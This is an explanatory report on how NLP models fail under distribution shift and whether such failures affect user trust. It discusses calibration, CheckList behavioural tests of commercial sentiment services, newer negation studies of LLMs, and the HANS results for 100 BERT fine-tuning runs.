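# Failures of Language Models on Unfamiliar Text and Their Effect on User Trust

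## What distribution shift is and how it is said to harm trust

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. People use it to sort reviews, translate, answer questions or hold a conversation. Distribution shift is a difference between the texts developers used to train or test a model and the texts users later give it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such systems, have often found that a model with a high test score does much worse after a shift. Some also say that the errors make users lose trust in these systems.

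### Why a test score covers only one kind of text

Take a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its developers collect, say, 10,000 reviews with the correct label attached, set 1,000 aside at random, and train on the other 9,000. Training needs a loss function, ℓ, which puts a number on how far the model's output for a text x lies from the right answer y. What the developers would like to make small is the average loss over every review the source could ever produce. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a doctoral thesis on shift, writes this quantity as

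$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\;\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

where p is the probability distribution from which the reviews and labels come and θ stands for the parameters. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has all the reviews, so training minimises the average over the n examples in hand:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)$$

The 1,000 held-out reviews are then used to test the model. Training never used them, so memorised answers don't help, and they were chosen at random, so accuracy on them is a fair estimate of accuracy on further reviews from p. Suppose the texts now come from a different distribution q, such as tweets about airlines. Neither the average above nor the held-out score depends on q. The model may still do well on the tweets, but the test gives no grounds for expecting it.

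A random split also puts the same quirks into the training and test sets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the CheckList testing method, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn that held-out sets often contain the same biases as the training data, so the score can overestimate performance in use. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) give an invented example in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*. A researcher gathers 500 customer emails from each of two organisations, A and B, to train a sentiment classifier. A treats its customers better, and its emails happen to contain the line "FROM-ORG-A". A model can get over 90% right largely by looking for that line. The held-out emails from A contain it too, so the model also scores well on the test. A rule like this, which gives right answers on the training distribution for the wrong reason, is called a shortcut,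 and it would be useless on email from a third company.

Text from the same population as the training data is in-distribution, and text from any other population is out-of-distribution.

### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide shifts by whether the change touches what decides the answer. They treat each text as a bundle of two sets of features. Background features, φ_b, are statistically independent of the right label y, and semantic features, φ_s, are not:

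$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x)),\qquad p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

Background shift is a change in the first set. Their example is a sentiment classifier that goes from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads. "Movie" gives way to "book", but words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay roughly the same, and the classifier still has the right label available for every book. Semantic shift is a change in the second set, and it dominates when users make a kind of request that training never covered. For example, a dialogue system for booking flights might receive a request for meal vouchers. If the system can only choose among the intents its developers gave it, every choice is wrong, and the only good response is to decline or pass the customer to a person.

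The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in real text than in theory. Arora and colleagues say that both often happen at once. They classify each case by the more prominent shift and, for simplicity, assume two separate sets of features. Some words don't fit neatly into either set. For example, "unpredictable" is praise when it describes a thriller's plot but criticism when it describes a car's brakes, so a change of topic can also change the evidence for the label.

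### The dispute over "out-of-distribution"

Under the broadest definition, a shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. Michel calls this too broad to be useful. For example, reversing every label in a two-way classification task while keeping the same texts would count as a shift, but no one could blame a model for failing it, since the two tasks contradict each other. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, also reject difference in distribution as a definition. They separate four meanings of the term (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and warn that people may believe they have made general progress when it holds for only some of them.

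Elangovan and colleagues raise a stronger objection. There is no agreed definition of "in-distribution" for text, so almost any sample can count as out-of-distribution, and anyone whose model fails on new data can blame the shift without risk of being proved wrong. They argue that the fault often lies in what the model learned. Their main example is BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, which they trained further to find statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). On the test set, 62.5% of its positive findings were correct. When experts checked 30 high-confidence findings from other abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, only 6 (20%) were correct.

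To see what the model had learned, the researchers built a small decision tree that used little more than surface patterns, such as how often each protein's name occurred and how few words separated the names from a trigger word. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. The tree reached 0.55 when they fitted it to the correct labels of the test set, 0.73 when they fitted it to BioBERT's outputs on the same texts, and 0.85 when they fitted it to BioBERT's outputs on the new abstracts. The tree matched BioBERT's outputs more closely than it matched the correct labels, which suggests that BioBERT relied on those patterns.

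This is good evidence for a shortcut but weaker evidence against shift. The researchers concede that correlation does not settle the cause, and they found no such clear patterns in a second dataset, about chemicals and proteins. Both explanations could also be true, since a shortcut does no visible damage until the texts change. Another possibility is that true cases are rarer in PubMed at large than in the training examples, where they made up about one in nine. The share of the model's findings that are correct would then fall even if the model worked exactly as before.

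The boundary is even harder to draw for today's large models. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train these models in stages, first on a vast body of general text and later on instructions and human preferences, and that companies often do not disclose the data. A coding request in an odd format may be familiar from the first stage but not the second, so the model has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction. An earlier survey, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), distinguished four places where a shift can occur among pretraining, later training and test data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) ensured that text was new to a model by training the model from scratch on machine-written children's stories without spelling mistakes and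 then adding typos.

The rest of this report uses "distribution shift" in the broad sense given at the start and specifies which two bodies of text are being compared in each case. Where a company keeps its training data secret, the comparison is between the texts used to test the model and the texts it is given in use. The term describes only a difference between texts, so showing that the difference caused a particular failure requires separate evidence, as the BioBERT case illustrates.

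### Confidence and calibration

An error on unfamiliar text does less harm if it comes with a sign of doubt. The usual sign is low confidence, where confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. A classifier computes a probability for each possible label, and the largest of these is its confidence. A chatbot can also state its confidence when a user asks, but the stated figure may differ from the probability the model computes.

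Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this ideal they use the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the accuracy and the average confidence within each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin B_m a weight in proportion to its size:

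$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each at 90% confidence, and 60 are right. All 100 fall into one bin, so its weight is 100/100 = 1, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points.

Because ECE is an average, it can hide the cases that matter after a shift. If we combine those 100 answers with 900 answers to familiar questions, also at 90% confidence, and 810 of the 900 are right, overall accuracy is 870 in 1,000 and the ECE falls to 0.03, which looks excellent. A low ECE also doesn't make confidence informative. A model that reports 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to doubt.

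Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate but worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier, mostly because they were overconfident. This is no longer a general rule, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. Results for recent language models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and scored the confidence they stated in words. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, although two models beat the human tester.

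All such results hold for the population of questions that produced them. Calibration, like average loss, is defined over a distribution, and the methods that Guo and colleagues tested for repairing it assume that training, validation and test data share one distribution. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already included distribution shift among five research problems about accidents. After a shift, they wrote, systems may perform poorly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while often remaining highly confident, though they give no figures. Their medical example, in which a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a human to inspect, is hypothetical. They say a good system should often perform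 well on the new distribution and should detect when it does not.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system because they expect it to perform well. Reliance is what the user does with the system's output, whether or not they say they trust it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) explains that experimenters measure the two differently. They measure trust with questionnaires and interviews. To measure reliance, they can ask a person for an estimate, show them the system's advice, and see how far they move towards it. Someone who first prices a house at 200,000, sees advice of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has moved halfway to the advice.

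People can use AI without trusting it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who doubted AI answers and used them anyway. Their comments included "It's terrible at math" and "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." A company that looked only at its usage figures would not detect these students' distrust.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. By that standard, a fall in trust is not always a loss. A user who stops consulting a system on topics where it fails has judged it correctly, but would be under-relying on it if they also abandoned it on topics where it works.

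### Three claims in one sentence

Papers often mention the connection between distribution shift and trust in passing, as if it needed no argument. Arora and colleagues write in their introduction that models at the time were prone to "unreliable or even catastrophic predictions that hurt user trust" on texts from a different distribution than the training data, and they cite the CheckList paper for support. Their sentence contains three claims that call for different evidence.

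1. Distribution shift causes failures. Testing this takes the same model on both kinds of text, since a model that errs equally often on familiar text has some other problem. The answer varies even within the 2021 paper, where accuracy on a new source ran from 22.6 points below the familiar one to 6.9 points above it.
2. The failures are severe and hard to foresee. "Catastrophic" speaks to severity. "Unreliable" is vaguer, and the natural reading is that neither the test score nor the model's confidence would have given warning.
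3. Users notice the failures and trust the system less. This takes people, and a measure of their trust before and after the errors.

The second and third claims are in tension. If a model fails silently, as the 2016 warning describes, and gives a wrong answer with full confidence, many users will have no reason to notice. Their trust then stays the same, and the harm is over-reliance. Trust falls only when something else reveals the error, such as the user's own knowledge or a later bad outcome.

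The CheckList paper is relevant to the first two claims at most. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote short, simple sentences and counted how often commercial and research models got them wrong, which gives evidence of how severe the failures are and how much standard tests miss. The paper offers only partial evidence about distribution shift. Two of its sentiment models were trained on film reviews and tested on sentences about airlines, a clear change of source, but the commercial services were tested without access to their training data. The participants in the user study were 18 people with NLP experience, who wrote tests for a model and rated the bugs they found, from "not a bug" to one that should keep any model out of production. Ribeiro and colleagues did not ask these participants, or any customers of the commercial services, whether they trusted the system less.

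## Commercial sentiment analysis under CheckList's simple sentences

CheckList tests a language system by giving it chosen sentences and checking its output. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the method from software engineering, where testers often use behavioural tests, examining what a program does with a given input without reading its code. It suits commercial services because outsiders can see a service's answers but not its model or training data. In November 2019 the researchers tried it on the sentiment analysis services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. All three got some very simple English sentences wrong almost every time.

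### How a CheckList test works

A tester starts with a grid whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are three types of test. Capabilities are aspects of language that a system has to handle whatever its task, such as negation, typos, the names of people and places, or the order of events. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities and expect testers to add more for their own field. The tester tries to put at least one test in each cell, but leaves a cell empty if no test makes sense there.

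A minimum functionality test checks one behaviour using short sentences with known answers, such as "This was a good flight", which is positive. An invariance test changes something in an existing text that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline, the sentiment should not become more positive.

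Only minimum functionality tests need correct labels. Invariance and directional tests compare a system's outputs for two versions of a text, so testers can use real, unlabelled tweets. To exclude small changes, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

Templates turn one idea into hundreds of cases. The researchers began with "I didn't love the food" and replaced three parts of it with slots:

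> I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}.

The tester then lists fillers for each slot, such as "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The software combines them in every possible way. These short lists give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". With 5 negations, 5 verbs and 20 things, there would be 500. All of the sentences are negative, so nobody has to label them individually.

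Google's service got 76.4% of the cases from this template wrong. The template's word lists need variety because a system may handle "didn't love" correctly and still get "can't say I like" wrong. To help testers fill these lists, the CheckList software includes a language model that suggests missing words. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these by sentiment.

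### Failure rates for five systems

Besides the three services, Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews. BERT scored 92.7% on it and RoBERTa 94.8%. The vendors listed social media as a use for their products, so the researchers wrote test sentences about airlines and altered real tweets addressed to airlines. The table shows the percentage of test cases each system failed.

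| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise, with neutral words in between | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
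| Change of opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Neutral statement | "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral statement | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Changed place name | Cuba becomes Canada | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Added web link or user handle | a random link at the end of a tweet | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
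| Added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, so these figures show weak points rather than average performance. They got similar results from the services in April 2020.

The worst results were worse than random guessing. For sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the researchers accepted either "positive" or "neutral". Picking one of the three labels at random would fail about a third of the time, but Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed every time. They probably gave "awful" far more weight than "but it wasn't", a shortcut that would label most complaints correctly.

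The invariance tests are closer to ordinary use because they start from real customer tweets. Each test makes a change that shouldn't affect the tweet's sentiment, so if the output changes, the service was wrong at least once. Adding a random link or handle changed Amazon's output for about one tweet in four, and switching a place name changed Google's for about one in five.

All three services correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are not unfair enough to fail so simple a check. BERT failed it, always labelling a sentence negative when it described someone as black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive when it described someone as Asian or straight.

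### High benchmark scores on sentences with negation

About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain some form of negation. BERT labelled 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. A developer might have concluded from these figures that the models could handle "not" and needed no further testing.

The benchmark and the templates can give such different results because a real review usually contains more than one clue. A critic who writes that a comedy is not funny may also call it dull and overlong, and a model that ignores "not" can still use "dull" to label the review correctly. The template sentence "The food is not poor" has no other clues, so it tests negation alone.

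The contrast between benchmark accuracy and results on the negation tests is much sharper for BERT than for RoBERTa. RoBERTa failed only 2.6% of the "not poor" cases and 7.2% of those with the negation at the end, which is roughly consistent with its 93.9% accuracy on the benchmark. Its highest failure rate on negation, 95.4%, was on neutral sentences, but its training data had no neutral label. Among the negation tests that don't depend on that label, only its 30.2% failure rate on negated praise looks bad.

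Ribeiro and colleagues found the same kind of gap in other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa had both beaten human accuracy on a benchmark that tests whether a system can tell if two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Yet both failed about 78% of pairs such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?", treating them as duplicates. RoBERTa also failed every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?". The researchers suspected that much of the models' accuracy came from shortcuts.

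### How easily testers found the failures

Microsoft's sentiment analysis team already had in-house benchmarks for negation and emojis, and it added examples to its tests whenever it or a customer found a bug. Ribeiro, who worked at Microsoft's research division, and the other researchers invited the team to a session of about five hours and did not show it the tests they had already written. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, and there was time to build about 20. Some covered things the researchers had not thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied criticism like "I wish it was good". The team found many bugs it had not known about, said it had tested negation more thoroughly than before, and planned to fix the bugs in its next model. The paper does not report the number of bugs, so the size of the gaps in the existing tests is unknown.

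In the user study, 18 participants, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to find faults in BERT's handling of the Quora questions. Six had no further guidance, six received a list of capabilities, and six received the list and the template tools. The averages per person were as follows, with bug severity rated from 1 to 5.

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
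|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases by about forty but raised the number of serious bugs found only from 5.5 to 6.2, a small difference for groups of six. People without the list mostly tested typos and vocabulary, and none of them tested negation. These results bear on whether anyone could have foreseen such failures. The benchmark score did not reveal them, but people, only one of whom had worked on the system before, found serious faults in an afternoon once they were told what to test.

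The paper does not report whether the services were less confident about the sentences they got wrong, so it is unclear whether low confidence could have alerted customers to the errors.

### Whether distribution shift caused the failures

Ribeiro and colleagues designed their tests to find bugs, and the tests cannot separate distribution shift from other causes of failure. For the commercial services, this is because the training data is undisclosed. The services may have been trained on thousands of tweets about airlines and still have learned a poor rule for negation.

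BERT and RoBERTa are more informative because their move from film reviews to airlines is a background shift. Measuring its effect would require filling the same templates with films and airlines, then comparing results on sentences such as "I thought the film would be awful, but it wasn't" and the version about a plane. If the models failed equally often on both versions, the change of topic would not explain the failures. The paper does not report this comparison, and its figures for benchmark sentences with negation cannot replace it, because those sentences differ from the templates in construction as well as topic.

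The two research models did better than all the commercial services on almost every test that did not need a neutral label, even though the models were trained on film reviews and the services were sold for use with social media. This is weak evidence that a change of topic was not the main cause of the failures, since the services may have used older or smaller models.

The failures on neutral sentences have a clearer explanation. SST-2 has only two labels, positive and negative, so the researchers counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. Training had not taught the models to give a probability in that range for a sentence like "The company is Australian." This is a semantic shift in the terminology of Arora, Huang and He. The mismatch is real, but anyone who knew the labels could have predicted it, and it reveals little about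 how the models handle language.

A failure rate on a template also differs from an error rate in use. If a customer's texts fall into types k, each type making up a share w_k of the total and having an error rate e_k, the overall error rate is

$$e=\sum_k w_k\,e_k$$

If one message in 200 ends with a negation such as "but it wasn't" and the service gets all of them wrong, these messages add half a percentage point to its overall error rate. CheckList estimates the error rate on each type of message (e_k) but not how common that type is (w_k).

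Even the estimate of e_k depends on which words fill the template. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a BERT model trained to answer questions about short passages. They gave it texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model failed 89.1% of the time when a man's name came first and a woman's second, but only 3.2% of the time when the order was reversed. A tester could get either figure, or anything between them, from this one template by choosing the names.

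A company that sells sentiment analysis for social media has in effect promised to handle "The food is not poor", and it makes little difference to its customers whether that sentence is out-of-distribution. A tester can also see that a system cannot handle a construction without knowing how common the construction is. Ribeiro and colleagues present CheckList as a complement to benchmarks, which remain the better guide to average performance. Their results therefore strongly support the claim that a high benchmark score can hide severe failures, but they are only weak evidence that distribution shift caused them.

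### Average-case and worst-case tests

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, criticise CheckList from the opposite side. They call it invaluable as a first step but argue that it may make systems look more reliable than they are. People write most of its test cases, and because they cannot guess which inputs will make a large model fail, the sentences they think of are unlikely to be the ones it handles worst.

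Their remedy is to let software search for the failures. A tester picks one kind of variation, such as spelling or grammar, and the program generates a set C(x) of altered versions of each text x. It then scores the system's output M(c) for every version c against the desired output y′. Let the score S be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An average-case test takes the mean over the versions of each text, and a worst-case test takes the minimum:

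$$r_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{1}{|C(x)|}\sum_{c\in C(x)}S\bigl(y',M(c)\bigr)$$

$$r_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\min_{c\in C(x)}S\bigl(y',M(c)\bigr)$$

If a classifier is tested on ten misspelt versions of each of 100 tweets and gets nine of the ten right every time, its average-case score is 0.9, but its worst-case score is 0 because it misclassifies one version of every tweet.

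This answers part of the objection about frequency. Tan and colleagues point out that an average-case test is only as good as the tester's knowledge of how often each variation occurs, while a worst-case test requires only a list of the variations that can occur. A user with an unusual dialect or a spelling difficulty may meet the worst case every day, even if it is rare among users as a whole.

They also want experts and representatives of the people affected to choose the variations and the pass marks before a system goes into use. Their example is software that grades school essays in Singapore, where many pupils don't speak English at home. A general-purpose checklist could not settle how the software should behave, because grammar typical of a second language should lower the mark in a test of English grammar but not in a history exam.

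The proposal also has weaknesses. The worst-case score can only stay the same or fall as the program tries more versions, so two scores are comparable only if both tests searched the same set. Tan and colleagues concede that generated text may miss "the nuances of reality", and they doubt that anyone could guarantee that text meant to imitate African American English really does so. They present worst-case assurance as a basis for trust in language technology but did not measure anyone's trust.

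### Negation tests of newer models

The services of 2019 are outdated, and few people would choose BERT for new work. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied CheckList-style tests to two general-purpose chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They altered 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and 50 yes/no questions, each in several ways. A model passed a test if its outputs for the original and altered text were related as expected.

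On sentiment, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini failed more than 26% of the time under any kind of change. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 88% of the negation tests and Gemini passed 78%. Both did worse on negated yes/no questions, where GPT-4o passed 66% and Gemini 60%. When the prompt included the relevant background facts, GPT-4o's pass rate rose to 84% but Gemini's only to 64%, although both answered 94% of the questions correctly by the ordinary measure.

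These numbers are rough, since a pass rate of 78% on 50 items has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The scoring is also open to dispute. The paper's formal rule for negation requires the answer to reverse, but its examples mostly preserve the meaning, such as changing "common" to "not uncommon". Some of the reported bugs may be reasonable readings. The label for "The traffic is heavy" went from negative to neutral when the sentence became "She thinks the traffic is heavy", which is arguably a report of someone else's opinion. The sentences also differ from those used in 2019, so the difference between the two failure rates doesn't measure progress. Still, none of these sentiment results are close to the near-total failures of the earlier services.

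Questions containing "not" have remained a problem for longer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports results for six openly available models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A model was correct if it gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. On prompts without negation, all six were correct about 89% of the time or more. They did much worse on negated prompts. Mistral v0.1 scored 53% and Qwen2.5 scored 64%, while guessing would score about 50%.

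In October 2026, a larger study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including recent commercial ones, on 105,048 pairs of prompts built from six existing benchmarks. Each pair has a plain version, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and one with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" inserted. Among prompts a model had answered correctly in the plain version, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37 to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When a model changed its answer, it nearly always named the right kind of thing, such as another city.

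In six of the eight models, whose probabilities the researchers could read, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer, though the strength of the link varied. One might have expected the reverse, since a model that is confident in "Madrid" should be better able to avoid it when the question is negated. But the researchers measured confidence on the plain question, so the study does not show that the models were equally confident in "Madrid" as an answer to the negated one.

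Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the models. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, a negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens a few favoured alternatives of the same kind. In failed cases, this correction still happened but was too small. When the researchers removed some of the retrieval and doubled negation's effect on the components that promote alternatives, the model still repeated its answer in 57.6% of the previously failed cases. They did not find that the retrieval components supported the original answer more strongly in failed cases, so the link with confidence is still not fully explained.

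They also trained the model to make a larger correction when it was more confident. The share of changed answers rose from 58.1% to 96.6% on questions from the benchmark that supplied the training data, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five other benchmarks. Both gains were about 38 points, so the improvement carried over to new sources, although the model remained worse on them.

What these failures mean depends partly on whether the models could reason before answering. Yoon and colleagues do not report the reasoning settings. Racharak and colleagues told their models to reply with only one of the allowed labels, but such an instruction does not always prevent visible working. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. The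 most accurate of the study's 36 models gained only 2.7 points from written reasoning compared with asking it for a direct answer, but 16.0 points compared with answers that the researchers started themselves and cut off after a few words. They did not study negation in particular, but their result means that a failure rate for quick answers may be a poor guide to how a model performs when it has time to work through the question.

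The questions are odd. Hardly anyone needs to ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any answer except Madrid would be correct. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen the questions and told it not to reject one "merely because it is unusual in ordinary conversation". They don't report how people answered the same questions, so we can't tell how many human readers would read the "not" as a mistake and answer "Madrid" too.

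A reasonable answer can also look like a mistake because of how people ordinarily use a phrase. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, with written reasoning switched off wherever possible, on questions that differed only in how they were negated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when a question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that English speakers often say "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so a model that answers "yes" may have understood the question as most people would.

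CheckList's sentences do not have this problem. "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" has one natural reading, and a passenger might well write it. None of these newer studies ran a comparable test on today's assistants, which would use negation where the answer matters to someone, such as a patient asking which painkillers do not contain ibuprofen, and would let the model reason as it does in normal use.

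## One hundred training runs with equal test scores and unequal generalisation

Nobody could trace CheckList's negation failures to distribution shift, because the vendors kept their training data secret. Researchers can do this for BERT on a task called natural language inference, because the training data is public and the model is small enough to train many times. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies that differed only in random details. All 100 scored about 84% on the standard test, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66% on one kind of simple sentence that the training data rarely covered.

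### Natural language inference and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me." "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", meaning that if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true. If the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the correct label is "neutral". These examples come from MNLI, a dataset with 392,702 training pairs.

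When every word of an MNLI hypothesis also appears in the premise, the right answer is usually "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models would use this pattern as a shortcut. They described three versions of the shortcut and counted the training pairs that supported or contradicted each.

| Shortcut | What the premise supposedly entails | Example of a wrong inference | Pairs for | Pairs against |
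|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

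The counts overlap, since every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. Even the 261 pairs that contradict the shortcut are weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to label those pairs as contradictions and still use the shortcut for everything else.

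The researchers used templates to build HANS, a test set for checking whether models had learned the shortcuts. It has 10,000 pairs for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so random guessing scores 50%. A model that follows the shortcuts scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other.

BERT and three older models came close to that pattern. They labelled almost all the entailed pairs correctly, but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs. BERT got every subject-object swap wrong, treating "The doctor saw the lawyer" as proof that "The lawyer saw the doctor". Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they were about equally accurate on both labels, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

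McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT did very well on HANS after this, and its MNLI score hardly moved (84.4% against 84.1%). This is much better evidence about cause than CheckList could give. The model could learn the distinction, and it had failed because the training data contained too few cases that required it. But when the researchers left some constructions out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the other added passives, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

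### The 100 copies of BERT

Developers pretrain BERT on general text and then fine-tune it on labelled examples of a task. To fine-tune it, they attach a small classifier with random initial parameters and shuffle the examples. A number called the random seed determines these initial parameters and the order of the examples.

The 100 copies differed only in the classifier's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Their pretrained parameters, training data and settings were the same. McCoy and colleagues used 9,815 MNLI pairs that were not in the training data as their standard test, and the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS, the copies differed most on non-entailed pairs with lexical overlap, where overall accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table shows accuracy for each construction in that group.

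| Construction | Premise and hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 9 | 67 | 33 |
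| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 4 | 1 |

All the copies shared some weaknesses. Every one failed on passives, and none scored above 14% overall on the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Even on the four constructions where the copies varied most, their average score was below the 50% expected from guessing. All of them therefore tended to follow the shortcuts, some much more than others.

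The researchers think this happened because many different settings of BERT's parameters give an equally low loss on MNLI. Chance details, such as the order of the examples, determine which of these settings a training run ends at.

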